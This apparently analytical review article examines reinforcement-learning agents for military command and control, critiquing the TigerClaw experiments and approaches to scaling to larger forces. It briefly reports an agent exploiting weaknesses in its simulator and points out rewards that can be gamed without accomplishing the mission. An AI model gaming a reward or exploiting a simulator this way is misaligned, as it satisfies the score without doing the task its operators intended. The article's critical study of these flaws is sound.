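# Reinforcement learning for military command-and-control decisions: speed, scale and the weak link to strategy

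## Command decisions, reinforcement learning, and why armies put them together

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces, which means deciding what they should do, ordering it, and adjusting as events unfold. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Military laboratories in several countries have tried to combine the two. Their researchers run a simulated battle many times, let a program (the agent) give the orders, and score it for results such as enemy losses or ground taken. They want software that can recommend or direct military action faster than a headquarters can, and for more units than a staff can follow at once. So far, nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

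### What a headquarters does

Suppose a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, is ordered to seize a bridge. The commander decides how to do it, but a staff of officers does most of the preparation. U.S. Army staffs follow the military decision-making process, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) sets out for junior leaders. When the mission arrives, the staff collects maps, intelligence and the higher headquarters' order, and works out how many hours it can spend on each stage of planning. The commander gives initial guidance, and the headquarters then sends out a warning order so that units can start moving before a plan exists.

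Mission analysis comes next, and the handbook breaks it into eighteen steps. The staff asks what the higher headquarters wants and why, which unwritten tasks the mission requires (to hold the bridge, the brigade must first clear the hill above it), what forces the brigade has, and how the enemy, terrain, weather and nearby civilians will affect any plan. Late in this stage, before writing any options, the staff also sets the criteria for judging them.

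Each of those options is a course of action (COA), a possible plan for accomplishing the mission. One COA for the bridge might be to attack straight down the road behind artillery fire, and another might be to cross upstream at night and take the bridge from the far bank. The staff tests each against what the enemy might do and compares them, the commander picks one, and the staff turns it into an order. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* describes much the same sequence for the alliance's larger joint headquarters.

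A machine looks most obviously useful at the testing stage. Officers "wargame" a COA by talking or moving markers through a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. According to *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process*, the work is manual and subjective, many assumptions go untested, and staffs may consider very few alternatives. Time pressure makes this worse. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units short of time often skip steps of the process, and that most trainers thought this tended to damage the mission. Eight years later, *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduced a new handbook meant to reverse the poor planning that trainers were still seeing in exercises.

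The commander's intent is a short part of the finished order that states what the operation is for and what end state it should reach. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it. The intent is most useful when the plan fails. Suppose it is to take a bridge intact by dawn so that the division's tanks can cross. If the boats sink, a battalion commander who knows this can improvise. She also knows not to call heavy artillery onto the bridge, even if that would kill every defender on it. Under the same doctrine, commanders should write "mission orders", which specify the result they want and leave the method to subordinates.

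### Three levels of war

The bridge is a tactical problem. At the tactical level, forces fight battles and engagements, and the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022) notes that engagements usually last minutes or hours. But nobody wants a bridge for its own sake. The division needs it in order to reach a rail junction, and the junction matters because an invading army draws its supplies through it. Linking engagements into a campaign of this kind, over weeks and across a whole region, is the work of the operational level. Above that, a government has decided to use force for a political end: it wants the invader to leave an ally's territory and negotiate, without drawing a third country into the war. That is the strategic level. (The U.S. Army divides it again, into national strategy and strategy for a particular theater, and warns that none of the levels has sharp boundaries.)

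Success at one level does not automatically produce success at the next. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997) opens with the point: "Tactical success in combat does not of itself guarantee victory in war." The brigade might take its bridge with almost no casualties on the day the invader switches its supplies to another railway. Or it might take the bridge by destroying the town beside it, and turn the ally's population against the campaign. Both would count as tactical victories. Under NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for conducting operations, tactical successes have some value of their own but are mainly means to strategic objectives.

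### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

An RL problem starts with a *state*, a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the brigade's companies are, how much ammunition they have, and where the enemy is. The agent picks an *action*, such as "send B Company to the marsh". The simulator computes the result and returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a number. Then the cycle repeats. A person has to write the *reward function*, which lists the reward for each outcome, such as destroying an enemy vehicle or taking a bridge. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network, hence the name deep reinforcement learning. A *rollout* is one run of the battle from start to finish under a given policy.

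Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the battle got there. Real commanders never see the full state, only reports, some of which are wrong. An agent in a realistic simulation also receives only a partial observation, which makes the problem considerably harder because the agent may need to remember where it last saw the enemy.

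The agent does not try to get the largest reward on its next move. Training pushes it towards the largest *return*, written G, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

G = Σ γᵏ · rₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Battles involve chance, so strictly the goal is to maximize the expected return, the average over many rollouts.

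Three steps at the bridge show what the formula does. Suppose that shelling an enemy outpost on the near bank earns 5 points at once and 1 more as the survivors retreat, but they blow up the bridge behind them, so the third step brings 0. Going round through the marsh costs a vehicle first (−1), then gains the far bank (+2), then the intact bridge (+10). With γ = 0.9:

- shelling the outpost: 5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 5.9
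- going through the marsh: −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.9

The marsh therefore scores higher. If γ is 0.5, however, shelling is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.5 and the marsh only −1 + 1 + 2.5 = 2.5, so an agent trained on that setting would shell the outpost and lose the bridge. The terrain, the enemy and the rewards are the same in both cases. The plan changes only because of the discount factor, γ, which a programmer might choose mainly to make training stable. Boron and Darken saw something like this in small simulated engagements, where they could steer the learned behaviour towards different principles of war, such as mass (the concentration of combat power), by changing the discount factor. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, describe this as one of the main results of Boron and Darken's study.

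The untrained policy acts more or less at random. After each batch of experience, an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more likely, and then the simulator runs again. Goecks and colleagues say this usually takes millions of simulation steps. The method's great attraction is that nobody has to tell the agent about the marsh. Its weakness is that the agent gets no commander's intent unless someone has managed to express it numerically. When something unforeseen happens, a human subordinate can fall back on the purpose of the operation, but the agent has only its policy, shaped by the rewards and situations it met in training.

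### Why the older planning software disappointed

Armies wanted planning software long before they considered RL. In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a program named after the Joint Force Air Component Commander (JFACC), the officer who directs a joint air campaign. Most of its prototypes used optimization to calculate the best routes and tasks for aircraft, and recalculated them as the situation changed. Around the same time the Army paid for the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), which expanded a commander's rough sketch of a battle into a detailed timetable of who does what and when. CADET relied on hierarchical planning, a classical technique that uses rules to break large tasks into smaller ones.

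DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making project (RAID) followed in the early 2000s. It tried to anticipate the enemy's plan and propose tactical responses, and algorithms for solving games worked best. Deep Green, also from DARPA, came later that decade. A commander would sketch a plan on a screen, one component would generate the futures that might follow, and another would rate those futures by likelihood and usefulness. The commander still did the planning. The Conflict Modeling, Planning and Outcome Experimentation program (COMPOEX), from the same period, attempted to support strategic decisions, which the more tactical tools did not. It connected models of political, economic and social effects to help senior military and civilian leaders plan whole campaigns.

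The best-known diagnosis of what went wrong comes from Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), who had worked on some of these projects. They wrote *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* for the Army Research Laboratory, where they had begun a project on AI for C2. They concede that the older tools tended to produce effective results once somebody had described the problem precisely. But each new weapon or tactic required a long and expensive manual effort to "rewire" the description and retune the method of solution. In the rule-based systems of the 1980s, rules piled up and interacted until nobody could maintain them. Optimization systems constantly needed new constraints, and game-based systems ended up with extremely convoluted rules for what each piece could do.

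They proposed a system that would learn both the problem and the solution from real or simulated experience, with little or no manual programming. They wrote that RL "offers exactly that promise". Goecks and colleagues, a group with largely the same members, repeated the argument in a journal article that year in slightly more cautious language. They replaced "unaffordable" with "costly", dropped the word "exactly", and added that the use of machine learning for real C2 was still debated.

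The cooler version seems right to me­as a matter of evidence.

A learning system still needs a simulator, and when a new drone appears on the battlefield, someone has to add it to the simulator, decide what destroying one is worth, and retrain the policy. That may well take less work than rewriting thousands of rules, but it is still manual. Early on, Goecks and colleagues looked for a simulator that ran faster than real time, ran in many copies at once, let them vary the conditions and represented combat realistically, and they found none that did all this without adaptation. Narayanan and colleagues listed a problem that rule-based systems also have as an open question for their project, namely how to make agents perform reasonably when a situation contains unfamiliar details.

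### The games that changed people's minds

In the mid-2000s, Jason Scholz and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation were already training RL agents in simplified war games called "microworlds", with military courses of action in mind. A run of RL successes in commercial and board games later prompted a larger wave of research.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. An OpenAI system then beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. OpenAI achieved this largely by scaling up existing RL algorithms, using thousands of graphics processors over ten months. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and commands tens or hundreds of units in real time. These video games resemble military command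 in that they involve hidden information, a thinking opponent, many units, and decisions whose benefits appear only much later.

Narayanan and colleagues slightly overstate the lesson. They credit RL with outperforming world champions in both video games and suggest that it may discover tactical concepts essentially "from scratch". Goecks and colleagues are more careful about StarCraft II. They say AlphaStar reached the highest competitive level, but mention that it also learned by imitating hundreds of thousands of recorded expert games. No army has a comparable archive of wars against an equal opponent. Goecks and colleagues also cite Walsh and colleagues, who rated ten games and ten C2 processes on features such as tempo, randomness and data availability. They concluded that real tasks differ greatly from most of these games, mainly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that an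 agent can learn to exploit.

### Adviser, director or commander

Arguments about "AI in command" often go wrong because people have different proposals in mind. The most modest is an adviser, a decision-support system that suggests or criticises COAs while a person keeps the authority to decide. An adviser need not use RL, and some newer ones draft plans with language models instead. A more ambitious proposal is an agent that gives orders to units itself, whether simulated units in an experiment or robots in the field. The most radical is to replace the commander with software that has the authority to decide what the force is for and what risks it should run.

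Evidence for one of these does not fully apply to the others. When the Army Research Laboratory trained an "artificial commander" to fight a brigade battle called TigerClaw, the agent directed simulated units. A good score is evidence that an agent can direct units in that simulator. Testing whether a tired staff would plan better with the agent's advice, however, requires an experiment with a staff.

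Definitions of command and control (C2) differ. The official one, reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, refers to "authority and direction by a properly designated commander". Goecks and colleagues use another Army definition, which describes C2 as the tasks and system that let commanders synchronize combat power. Software could plausibly do much of this synchronizing without holding any authority. Replacing commanders would be harder, because under U.S. Army doctrine they can delegate authority but never responsibility, and a program cannot answer for a decision in the way an officer can.

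The laboratory's own goal combines the roles of adviser and director. Narayanan and colleagues see a need, by 2035, for AI-enabled C2 systems that plan, carry out and assess campaigns continuously, in place of today's deliberate planning cycles. The systems would serve multi-domain operations, which combine land, air, sea, space and cyberspace, and would find and exploit "windows of superiority", brief openings in which the enemy is vulnerable. The authors expect forces to be mostly robots by then. The systems would give recommendations to human commanders and detailed commands to the robots. The 2035 goal therefore keeps human commanders in place, although the report elsewhere looks forward to an AI system "capable of performing C2", which on its own sounds like replacing them.

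### Strategic mapping

That goal speaks of campaigns, while the laboratory's first experiments dealt with a single brigade-scale battle. In a human headquarters, operational art covers the distance between the two. NATO describes it as the critical link between strategy and tactics, and it depends heavily on the commander's judgement and experience. An RL agent needs some counterpart. Call it strategic mapping: the link from an agent's choices to the operational and political aims they should serve. (The phrase is a convenient label and not a term of military doctrine.)

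In the bridge example, strategic mapping is the justification for giving 10 points for the crossing and only 5 for the outpost. It should also cut the 10 to zero when the invader's supplies move to another railway. A staff maintains this link to strategy, imperfectly, by reading the higher headquarters' intent and asking why it wants the bridge. In an RL system, somebody has to build the link into the rewards, supply it through human guidance, or check for it before anyone acts on the output. The question is whether RL can make command decisions faster and for larger forces while keeping them tied to the purpose of the war, and, where that link is weak, who or what can strengthen it in the time that remains.

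## How a battle is turned into a learning problem

Military experts at the Captain's Career Course, an Army school at Fort Benning, Georgia, wrote TigerClaw, the battle in which the Army Research Laboratory trained its "artificial commander". A Blue (friendly) task force with Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, artillery and helicopters has to cross the Thar Thar Wadi, a dry riverbed, destroy the Red (enemy) force there, and seize Objective Lion on the far side. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Blue needs Lion so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. The experts also supplied a likely plan for each side, based on doctrine.

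A captain could start planning from that description, but an RL agent needed it turned into states, actions and rewards inside a simulator. The laboratory did this twice, in the commercial video game StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military simulator. Much of the agents' behavior resulted from choices the researchers made at this stage, some of which they made because they had no better option.

### Rebuilding the wadi in a video game

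StarCraft II is a science-fiction game, so the researchers had to find stand-ins for real terrain and forces. They used the game's map editor to draw a desert of 256 by 256 tiles, the largest size available, with a wadi running through it that was impassable except at a few crossing points. They then replaced the appearance of existing game units with standard military map symbols and changed the units' characteristics.

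| Unit in TigerClaw | Stand-in from StarCraft II |
|---|---|
| Armour | Siege tank, in tank mode |
| Artillery | Siege tank, in siege mode |
| Mechanized infantry | Hellion, a fast buggy |
| Mortar | Marauder, a heavy foot soldier |
| Aviation | Banshee, an attack aircraft |
| Anti-armour | Reaper, a raider with a jetpack |
| Infantry | Marine |

The new characteristics vary in quality. Goecks and colleagues took speeds from the scenario's operations order and weapon ranges from open sources, scaled to the map. They had to estimate damage and health (how much fire a unit can take), and say they were guided by the aim of creating a conflict that would challenge both sides. That aim suits game design, but in a military experiment it means that the researchers set the exchange rate between tanks and armoured infantry, which largely decides the battle, partly to keep the contest close. Each unit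 also usually had a single weapon, although a real company carries several kinds. Goecks and colleagues say that greater accuracy would need wargaming experts.

The researchers made the Blue units completely passive, so they do not shoot back unless the agent tells them to. Real soldiers return fire without waiting for orders from brigade headquarters. Red could either follow a fixed script or be controlled by the game's built-in computer player in an all-out attack, labeled "suicide" in the editor. This built-in player has ten levels, from a beginner to one that cheats by using information hidden from ordinary players. The reported agent fought the built-in player, but Goecks and colleagues do not say at which level.

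Later papers reuse the scenario with different details, which makes scores hard to compare. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) lists 16 Blue units and 17 Red ones, with Red defending three main crossings. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes only two viable crossings. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has four crossings, and its label for the scenario suggests five Blue units against six Red.

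### What the agent sees and what it can order

At each step, the original StarCraft agent receives 20 map layers, each a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each layer records one kind of fact, such as unit type, unit health, or whether Blue can see a given cell. Seven layers cover the whole battlefield coarsely, and thirteen show the part currently on screen in more detail. The agent also receives 13 features that have no location, including the player's resources and build queues, which come from the game's economy and mean little in a brigade attack. The input totals more than 80,000 numbers, none of which represents the mission's purpose.

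A neural network condenses these numbers. Its convolutional layers detect local patterns in the maps, such as a cluster of units near a crossing, while a separate layer processes the 13 other features. The researchers added a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer so that the agent's earlier observations can influence its current actions, which helps when a Red unit drives out of sight.

The network outputs an action and a location on the map. Narayanan and colleagues list six actions: do nothing, select a point, select the whole army, move, attack, and patrol. Four of these need a location, and each coordinate has 64 possible values, giving 4,096 locations. To send one tank unit to the northern crossing, the agent must select the unit and then give it an order, as a player would with a mouse.

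A brigade commander using mission orders would leave the route to a battalion's officers, but the StarCraft agent has no officers under it, so it also has to make their decisions, including the route.

### Ten points for a riverbed

StarCraft II normally scores players by the value of their units and buildings. The researchers replaced this with four rules:

- +10 when a Blue unit crosses the wadi
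- −10 when it retreats back across
- +10 when a Red unit is destroyed
- −10 when a Blue unit is destroyed

The penalty for retreating looks minor, but without it a unit could drive back and forth over the wadi and collect 10 points on every trip. (Narayanan and colleagues give the penalty in their text and leave it out of their summary table.)

With the unit lists from *COA-GPT*, suppose all 16 Blue units cross, destroy all 17 Red units, and lose three of their own on the far side. Ignoring the discount factor, the score is 160 + 170 − 30 = 300. Losing ten units instead would lower it to 230, still a high score for a task force that has lost most of its strength. Trading one Blue unit for one Red unit leaves the score unchanged, and a scout counts as much as a tank company. The published rules award no points for Objective Lion, or for opening the way east for the division, which is why Blue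 is attacking. The researchers knew the reward was crude, and Narayanan and colleagues planned to add rewards drawn from the commander's intent in the scenario's warning order, for example for keeping units together as teams.

### The actor and the critic

A battle runs for hundreds of steps, so if Blue finishes with 230 points, it is hard to tell which of its orders deserve the credit. To address this, the laboratory used an established algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) tested A3C on Atari games, simulated car racing and mazes.

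Two things learn side by side. The *actor* is the policy, and it gives the orders. The *critic* gives no orders. It estimates the *value* of each state, V(s), meaning the return that the actor can expect from there onwards. After the actor has played a few more steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected, and the difference is the *advantage*:

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

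Here r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards over the next k steps, γ is the discount factor, V(sₖ) is the critic's estimate for the state Blue has reached, and V(s₀) is its estimate for the state Blue started from.

Suppose the critic values Blue's position on the near bank at 40 points, and the actor sends a tank unit over a crossing. In the next three steps, Blue gains 10 points for the crossing, loses 10 when Red destroys the tanks' escort, and gains 10 for destroying a Red unit. The critic values the new position at 50. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 10 − 9 + 8.1 + 36.45 = 45.55, so the advantage is 45.55 − 40 = 5.55. Because the order turned out better than expected, the algorithm makes it slightly more likely in similar states. If the critic had valued the starting position at 60, the advantage would have been −14.45, and the algorithm would have made the order less likely. In both cases,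 the algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the starting position towards 45.55.

The algorithm moves the network's parameters a small step in the direction A · ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that raises this probability, so a positive advantage A raises it and a negative one lowers it. Comparing with the critic's estimate makes learning steadier. When Blue is already winning, it scores points after almost any order, and without the comparison bad orders would get credit too.

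"Asynchronous" means that many copies of the simulator run at once, each running its own battle and sending updates to a shared network. Mnih and colleagues found that having the copies in different situations at any moment stabilizes training. They also added a small bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, to make it less likely to settle too early on a poor tactic.

### The same battle in OpSim

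Cole Engineering Services built OpSim to help staffs compare plans. It connects to SitaWare, the software underlying the Army's command-post system, and can rank Blue plans by casualties, equipment losses, ammunition and fuel. OpSim had no interface for RL, so the laboratory and the company added one.

The OpSim agent gets no map images. It works from 17 features:

- **condition and supplies:** damage, equipment losses, fuel used, ammunition used, total ammunition
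- **position and capability:** x and y location, type of equipment, maximum speed, weapon range, sensor range
- **mission and combat:** distance and direction to the goal, enemies perceived, fire support, whether it is taking fire, whether it is engaging targets

Eight of the 12 available actions concern movement: forward, backward, left, right, speed up, slow down, turn towards the goal, and halt. The other four are to fire, call for fire support, react to contact with the enemy, and do nothing.

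The rewards are smaller than in StarCraft. Destroying an enemy earns 1 point and damaging one earns 0.5, with equal penalties when the same happens to Blue. The agent also loses 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre between it and its goal, so this score, unlike the StarCraft one, encourages Blue to move towards a particular place on the map. At 20 kilometres the agent loses 0.2 points a step, so it loses as many points by waiting five steps as by losing a unit.

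Goecks and colleagues write that their agents used no pre-coded expert knowledge and learned effective behaviour entirely from experience. That is a fair description of the tactics, but less so of the set-up, because the agents could choose "react to contact", a drill that soldiers practise, as a ready-made action. A person also chose the goal and told the agent where the goal was. The training method was A2C, the version of actor-critic in which the parallel copies update together.

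### "Slightly" or "significantly"?

After 8,000 training battles, the researchers tested the StarCraft agent in 100 rollouts. They compared it with a program that acted randomly and with a human player who fought 10 battles against the same built-in opponent. The agent scored slightly higher than the human and lost fewer Blue units.

In OpSim the opponent was again software. The researchers compared the trained agent over 100 rollouts with a rule-based commander that military experts had written to follow doctrine. Under the agent, average Blue losses were 0.4 units, down from about 4 under the rule-based commander, and average Red losses were 8.4, up from 5.4. The agent destroyed about 21 Red units for each unit it lost, while the rule-based commander destroyed between one and two. Narayanan and colleagues had reported a similar drop in Blue losses, from about 4 to 0.5, after an earlier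 training run.

In their introduction and conclusions, Goecks and colleagues write that such agents can "significantly" outperform both human and doctrine-based baselines. The word seems reasonable for the doctrine-based baseline, at least in its everyday sense, but not for the human one, because their results section uses "comparable" and "slightly better" for that comparison and they report no statistical test. Narayanan and colleagues had described the same StarCraft experiment more modestly, calling the agent's strategies comparable to those of a competent human player.

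Even "comparable" is weakly supported. Ten games by one player provide little evidence about human commanders in general. Goecks and colleagues give no information about the player's experience, and no brigade commander with a staff took part. Playing StarCraft in real time also requires quick clicking, so the contest partly measures hand speed.

The agent's 100 rollouts are weaker evidence than they appear, because they repeat the same battle on the same ground against the same kind of opponent. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, and Goecks and Waytowich note that the randomness in TigerClaw comes mainly from small variations in weapon speed. The rollouts therefore give a good estimate of how this policy performs in this battle, but almost no information about how it would perform in a different one.

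Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022) ran a better check in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, using the StarCraft version with the same rewards and about 112,000 training battles. They trained plain A3C agents and agents with a human-guided curriculum. For the guided agents, the program replayed a recorded human battle until near its end, then let the agent finish it. As the agent improved, the program handed over control progressively earlier in the battle. Some agents saw an image of the battlefield with its terrain, and others saw only a list of data about the units.

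| Who commanded Blue | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Net points from these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142.0 |
| Guided agent, with map image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102.3 |
| Guided agent, unit data only | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24.2 |
| Plain agent, with map image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 14.5 |
| Plain agent, unit data only | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11.1 |

The last column applies the scenario's 10-point rules to the average losses that Waytowich and colleagues report, and leaves out the points for crossing.

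Plain agents of the kind that had slightly outperformed a human the year before now lost almost as many units as they destroyed. Only the guided agent with the map came close to the human on Blue losses, and it still left about four more Red units alive than the human did. Waytowich and colleagues somewhat overstate this result when they write in their abstract that the guided agent matched the human expert.

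A stronger human player would explain why the plain agents lost their lead and looked so much worse. But the researchers had also changed what the agent saw and reduced its choice of places from a 64-by-64 grid to a 3-by-3 one, which may have hurt it. Neither paper establishes the cause. The first result is also puzzling because Goecks and colleagues say their agents needed over 40 million training steps for satisfactory results, but at the rate they give, 8,000 battles come to only about 5 million steps.

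Goecks and Waytowich later had a human expert play 15 battles, who achieved a higher mean score, fewer Blue losses and more Red losses than any of the RL agents. They took the RL figures from the 2022 paper, so their study adds a second human baseline but does not retest the agents. Their result still agrees with the earlier evidence. Based on the StarCraft evidence as a whole, plain RL has probably not matched a good human player at TigerClaw.

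The OpSim result has no such counter-evidence, but its significance depends on how good the rule-based commander was, and a set of doctrinal rules may be easy to beat. Goecks and colleagues also do not make clear how Red made its decisions in that test. In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), who worked on another project at the same laboratory, called existing AI algorithms "woefully inadequate for complex decision-making" and considered OpSim and similar tools poorly suited to developing AI.

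### Would an officer fight this way?

The OpSim agent kept its losses down by engaging the enemy only with its armour and fighting infantry companies, which have the Abrams tanks and Bradleys, and keeping vulnerable units away.

Many officers would recognise the idea, which concentrates combat power and avoids sending weak units into a fight they would lose. When staffs screen a COA, they ask among other things whether it is acceptable, suitable and feasible. Goecks and Waytowich briefly define these tests in the instructions for their own planning software. A COA is acceptable if it balances cost and risk with the advantage gained, and an average loss of 0.4 units seems acceptable by that test.

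Suitability is harder to judge, because a suitable COA accomplishes the mission, and Goecks and colleagues report casualties but not how often Blue took Lion. An officer would also want to know what the idle units were supposed to be doing. Scouts are meant to find the enemy before the tanks meet it, and some units must hold the crossings so that a division can use them. A tactic that leaves these jobs undone can still score well, because the agent gets no reward for them.

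A plan is feasible if the force can carry it out with the time, space and resources it has. A few companies doing all the fighting would use up fuel and ammunition quickly. OpSim tracks both, but the reward function doesn't penalize their use. The StarCraft agents suggest what can happen when movement carries no penalty. The guided agent with the map drove its tanks nearly four times as far as the human did and flew its aircraft about three and a half times as far. Waytowich and colleagues acknowledge that this could have meant higher fuel use.

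The researchers may also have written part of the tactic into the reward. A follow-up paper, *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022), penalized any unit without an assigned goal for moving. Narayanan and colleagues mention "no goal reward updates" before their final training run, which could be the same rule. If it is, some of the units that stayed safely in the rear did so because the reward penalized them for moving.

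In the follow-up, Park and colleagues gave the agent 14 actions and 481 observations, 37 for each of Blue's 13 units. They made Blue stronger than Red, citing the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about a three-to-one advantage, and Red followed a plan written by a person. The agent learned to use its Apache helicopters early in training and to call for artillery later. It eventually sent an armour company along a northern route, which the human-written Blue plan had not used, to avoid detection and destroy Red's artillery early. Over ten evaluation runs, Blue destroyed the whole Red force with few losses, and Park and colleagues report that its units reached their objectives.

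That plan is a better answer to the question about suitability than the earlier one. A staff might well want to wargame the northern route, but it would have to do so knowing that the agent had complete information about its own units, that the terrain and equipment never changed during training, and that Red never tried to block the route. It would also have to rule out a software fault, because Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control*, found that their agent exploited weaknesses in the simulator.

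## Commanding larger forces: what happens as the number of units grows

The Army Research Laboratory's OpSim agent had 12 actions to choose from. If one agent had to choose among 12 actions for each of ten units at once, it would face 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion, at every step of the battle. Each additional unit multiplies that number by 12, so an eleventh would bring it to 743 billion. Training can sample only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and the agent has to estimate the value of the rest from the ones it has tried.

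Human commanders rarely face this problem because lower-ranking officers settle the details. Many attempts to scale up RL copy this hierarchy. One version has worked with six or nine units a side, but a more ambitious one, with up to 27, failed badly.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose a scout company climbs a hill early in a battle and spots Red's artillery. Sixty steps later, Blue's helicopters destroy the guns, and the force receives 10 points. The climb made the strike possible, but the algorithm has only a record of about 600 moves by ten units, followed by a 10-point reward. If the result is higher than the critic's estimate, training makes all the recent moves slightly more likely, including bad ones such as a tank company driving into a swamp.

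Blue does better on average when the scouts climb the hill, so their contribution becomes visible over enough battles. But the other nine units are also trying different actions, and the random variation in their results obscures the scouts' effect. Each extra unit adds noise, so the agent needs more battles to learn that the climb was worthwhile. Discounting makes this harder still, because with a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points sixty steps away are worth only about 0.02 points now.

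### Adding ranks

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level agent uses a coarse picture of the battle to give each group of units a task, such as an area to occupy. Low-level agents then act step by step until they arrive or their time runs out. The high-level agent then receives a reward for what happened in the meantime and chooses again. In 1999, Richard Sutton and colleagues called such a task an *option*. Unlike an ordinary action, which lasts one step, an option lasts several and ends when a set condition is met.

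If the same ten units are split into two groups of five on a map with nine areas, the high agent has 9 × 9 = 81 ways to send the groups to areas. If a separate low agent then gives orders to each group, each low agent chooses among 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations. The total is 81 + 2 × 248,832 = 497,745, about 124,000 times smaller than 62 billion. If every unit chooses its own action, the total drops to 81 + 10 × 12 = 201.

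With this saving, no agent compares combinations of actions across groups any more. The best plan might be for unit 2 to attack exactly when unit 9, in the other group, draws the enemy's fire, but no agent would look for it. Black and Darken (2024) warn in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* that the best solution within a hierarchy may not be the best solution to the original problem. The last drop, to 201, comes from letting units decide separately, not from the hierarchy. The high agent helps by giving five units the same destination. It also eases the credit problem, because it decides so rarely that a late reward is only a few decisions away.

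The strictest form is *feudal* RL, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1992. Under its "reward hiding" rule, a manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out its order, even if the overall mission fails. This makes learning easier because a company loses no points for another company's mistakes. Under its "information hiding" rule, each level sees only what it needs for its own decisions, and a subordinate does not know its manager's goal.

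Information hiding also withholds the commander's intent, so a feudal subordinate has no basis for departing from an order that no longer makes sense.

Rood tried the feudal approach on wargames in a 2022 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy*. Black and Darken (2024), in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, list the thesis among studies that had good results in small scenarios but poor results in larger ones.

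### Fixed views, shared policies and switching

The agent's input also has to stay the same size as the number of units grows. Park and colleagues' OpSim agent received a separate set of numbers for each Blue unit, so adding a unit would require widening the network and retraining it. Black and Darken designed a seven-by-seven grid that stays the same size on any map and is centred on the unit whose turn it is. The inner five-by-five cells show the nearby area exactly. Each of the 24 cells around the edge holds a weighted sum of everything in a 15-degree slice of the rest of the map, with less weight for things further away. With 18 such grids, for facts such as terrain and unit health, the unit always receives 882 numbers, compared with 2,592 for a full view of a 12-by-12 board.

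The edge cells lose detail. Under Black and Darken's formula, a full-strength enemy four hexagons away adds 0.775 to its slice of the health grid, and two half-strength enemies at that distance together add the same amount.

One network can also control every unit. In Black and Darken's experiments, it moves the units one after another, and one of the 18 grids marks whose turn it is. Each unit can move to one of six neighbouring hexagons or stay put. For a side with ten units, the network therefore evaluates 70 options a turn, instead of the 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) combinations it would face if it chose all the moves at once. All the units' experience trains the same policy. However, the network has to move the first unit before it chooses moves for the rest.

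German researchers instead split the choice of an order into stages. Their simulator, ReLeGSim, models ground combat at the level of a battalion, a force of several companies. In the version that Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, the agent picks a company, then a type of order, then details such as the destination. At each stage, the program removes impossible choices, such as requesting artillery when no target is in range.

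In *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024) had the agent compose orders from a small vocabulary of numbers and words like "move" and "artillery", because their original list of actions had grown enormously. The 2025 team dropped this approach, partly because the number of possible orders had also become too large to learn from.

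A different approach is to keep several policies and switch between them. For each policy, Black and Darken train a second network to predict the final score if Blue follows that policy from the present position to the end. Whenever a unit has to move, the program uses the policy with the highest predicted score. This scored 62.6% better than the best single policy. Adding policies helped even when they were poor on average, presumably because each was good at something. However, each prediction assumes that Blue will follow the same policy to the end, which is odd because the program may switch to another one move later.

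### What happened as the forces grew

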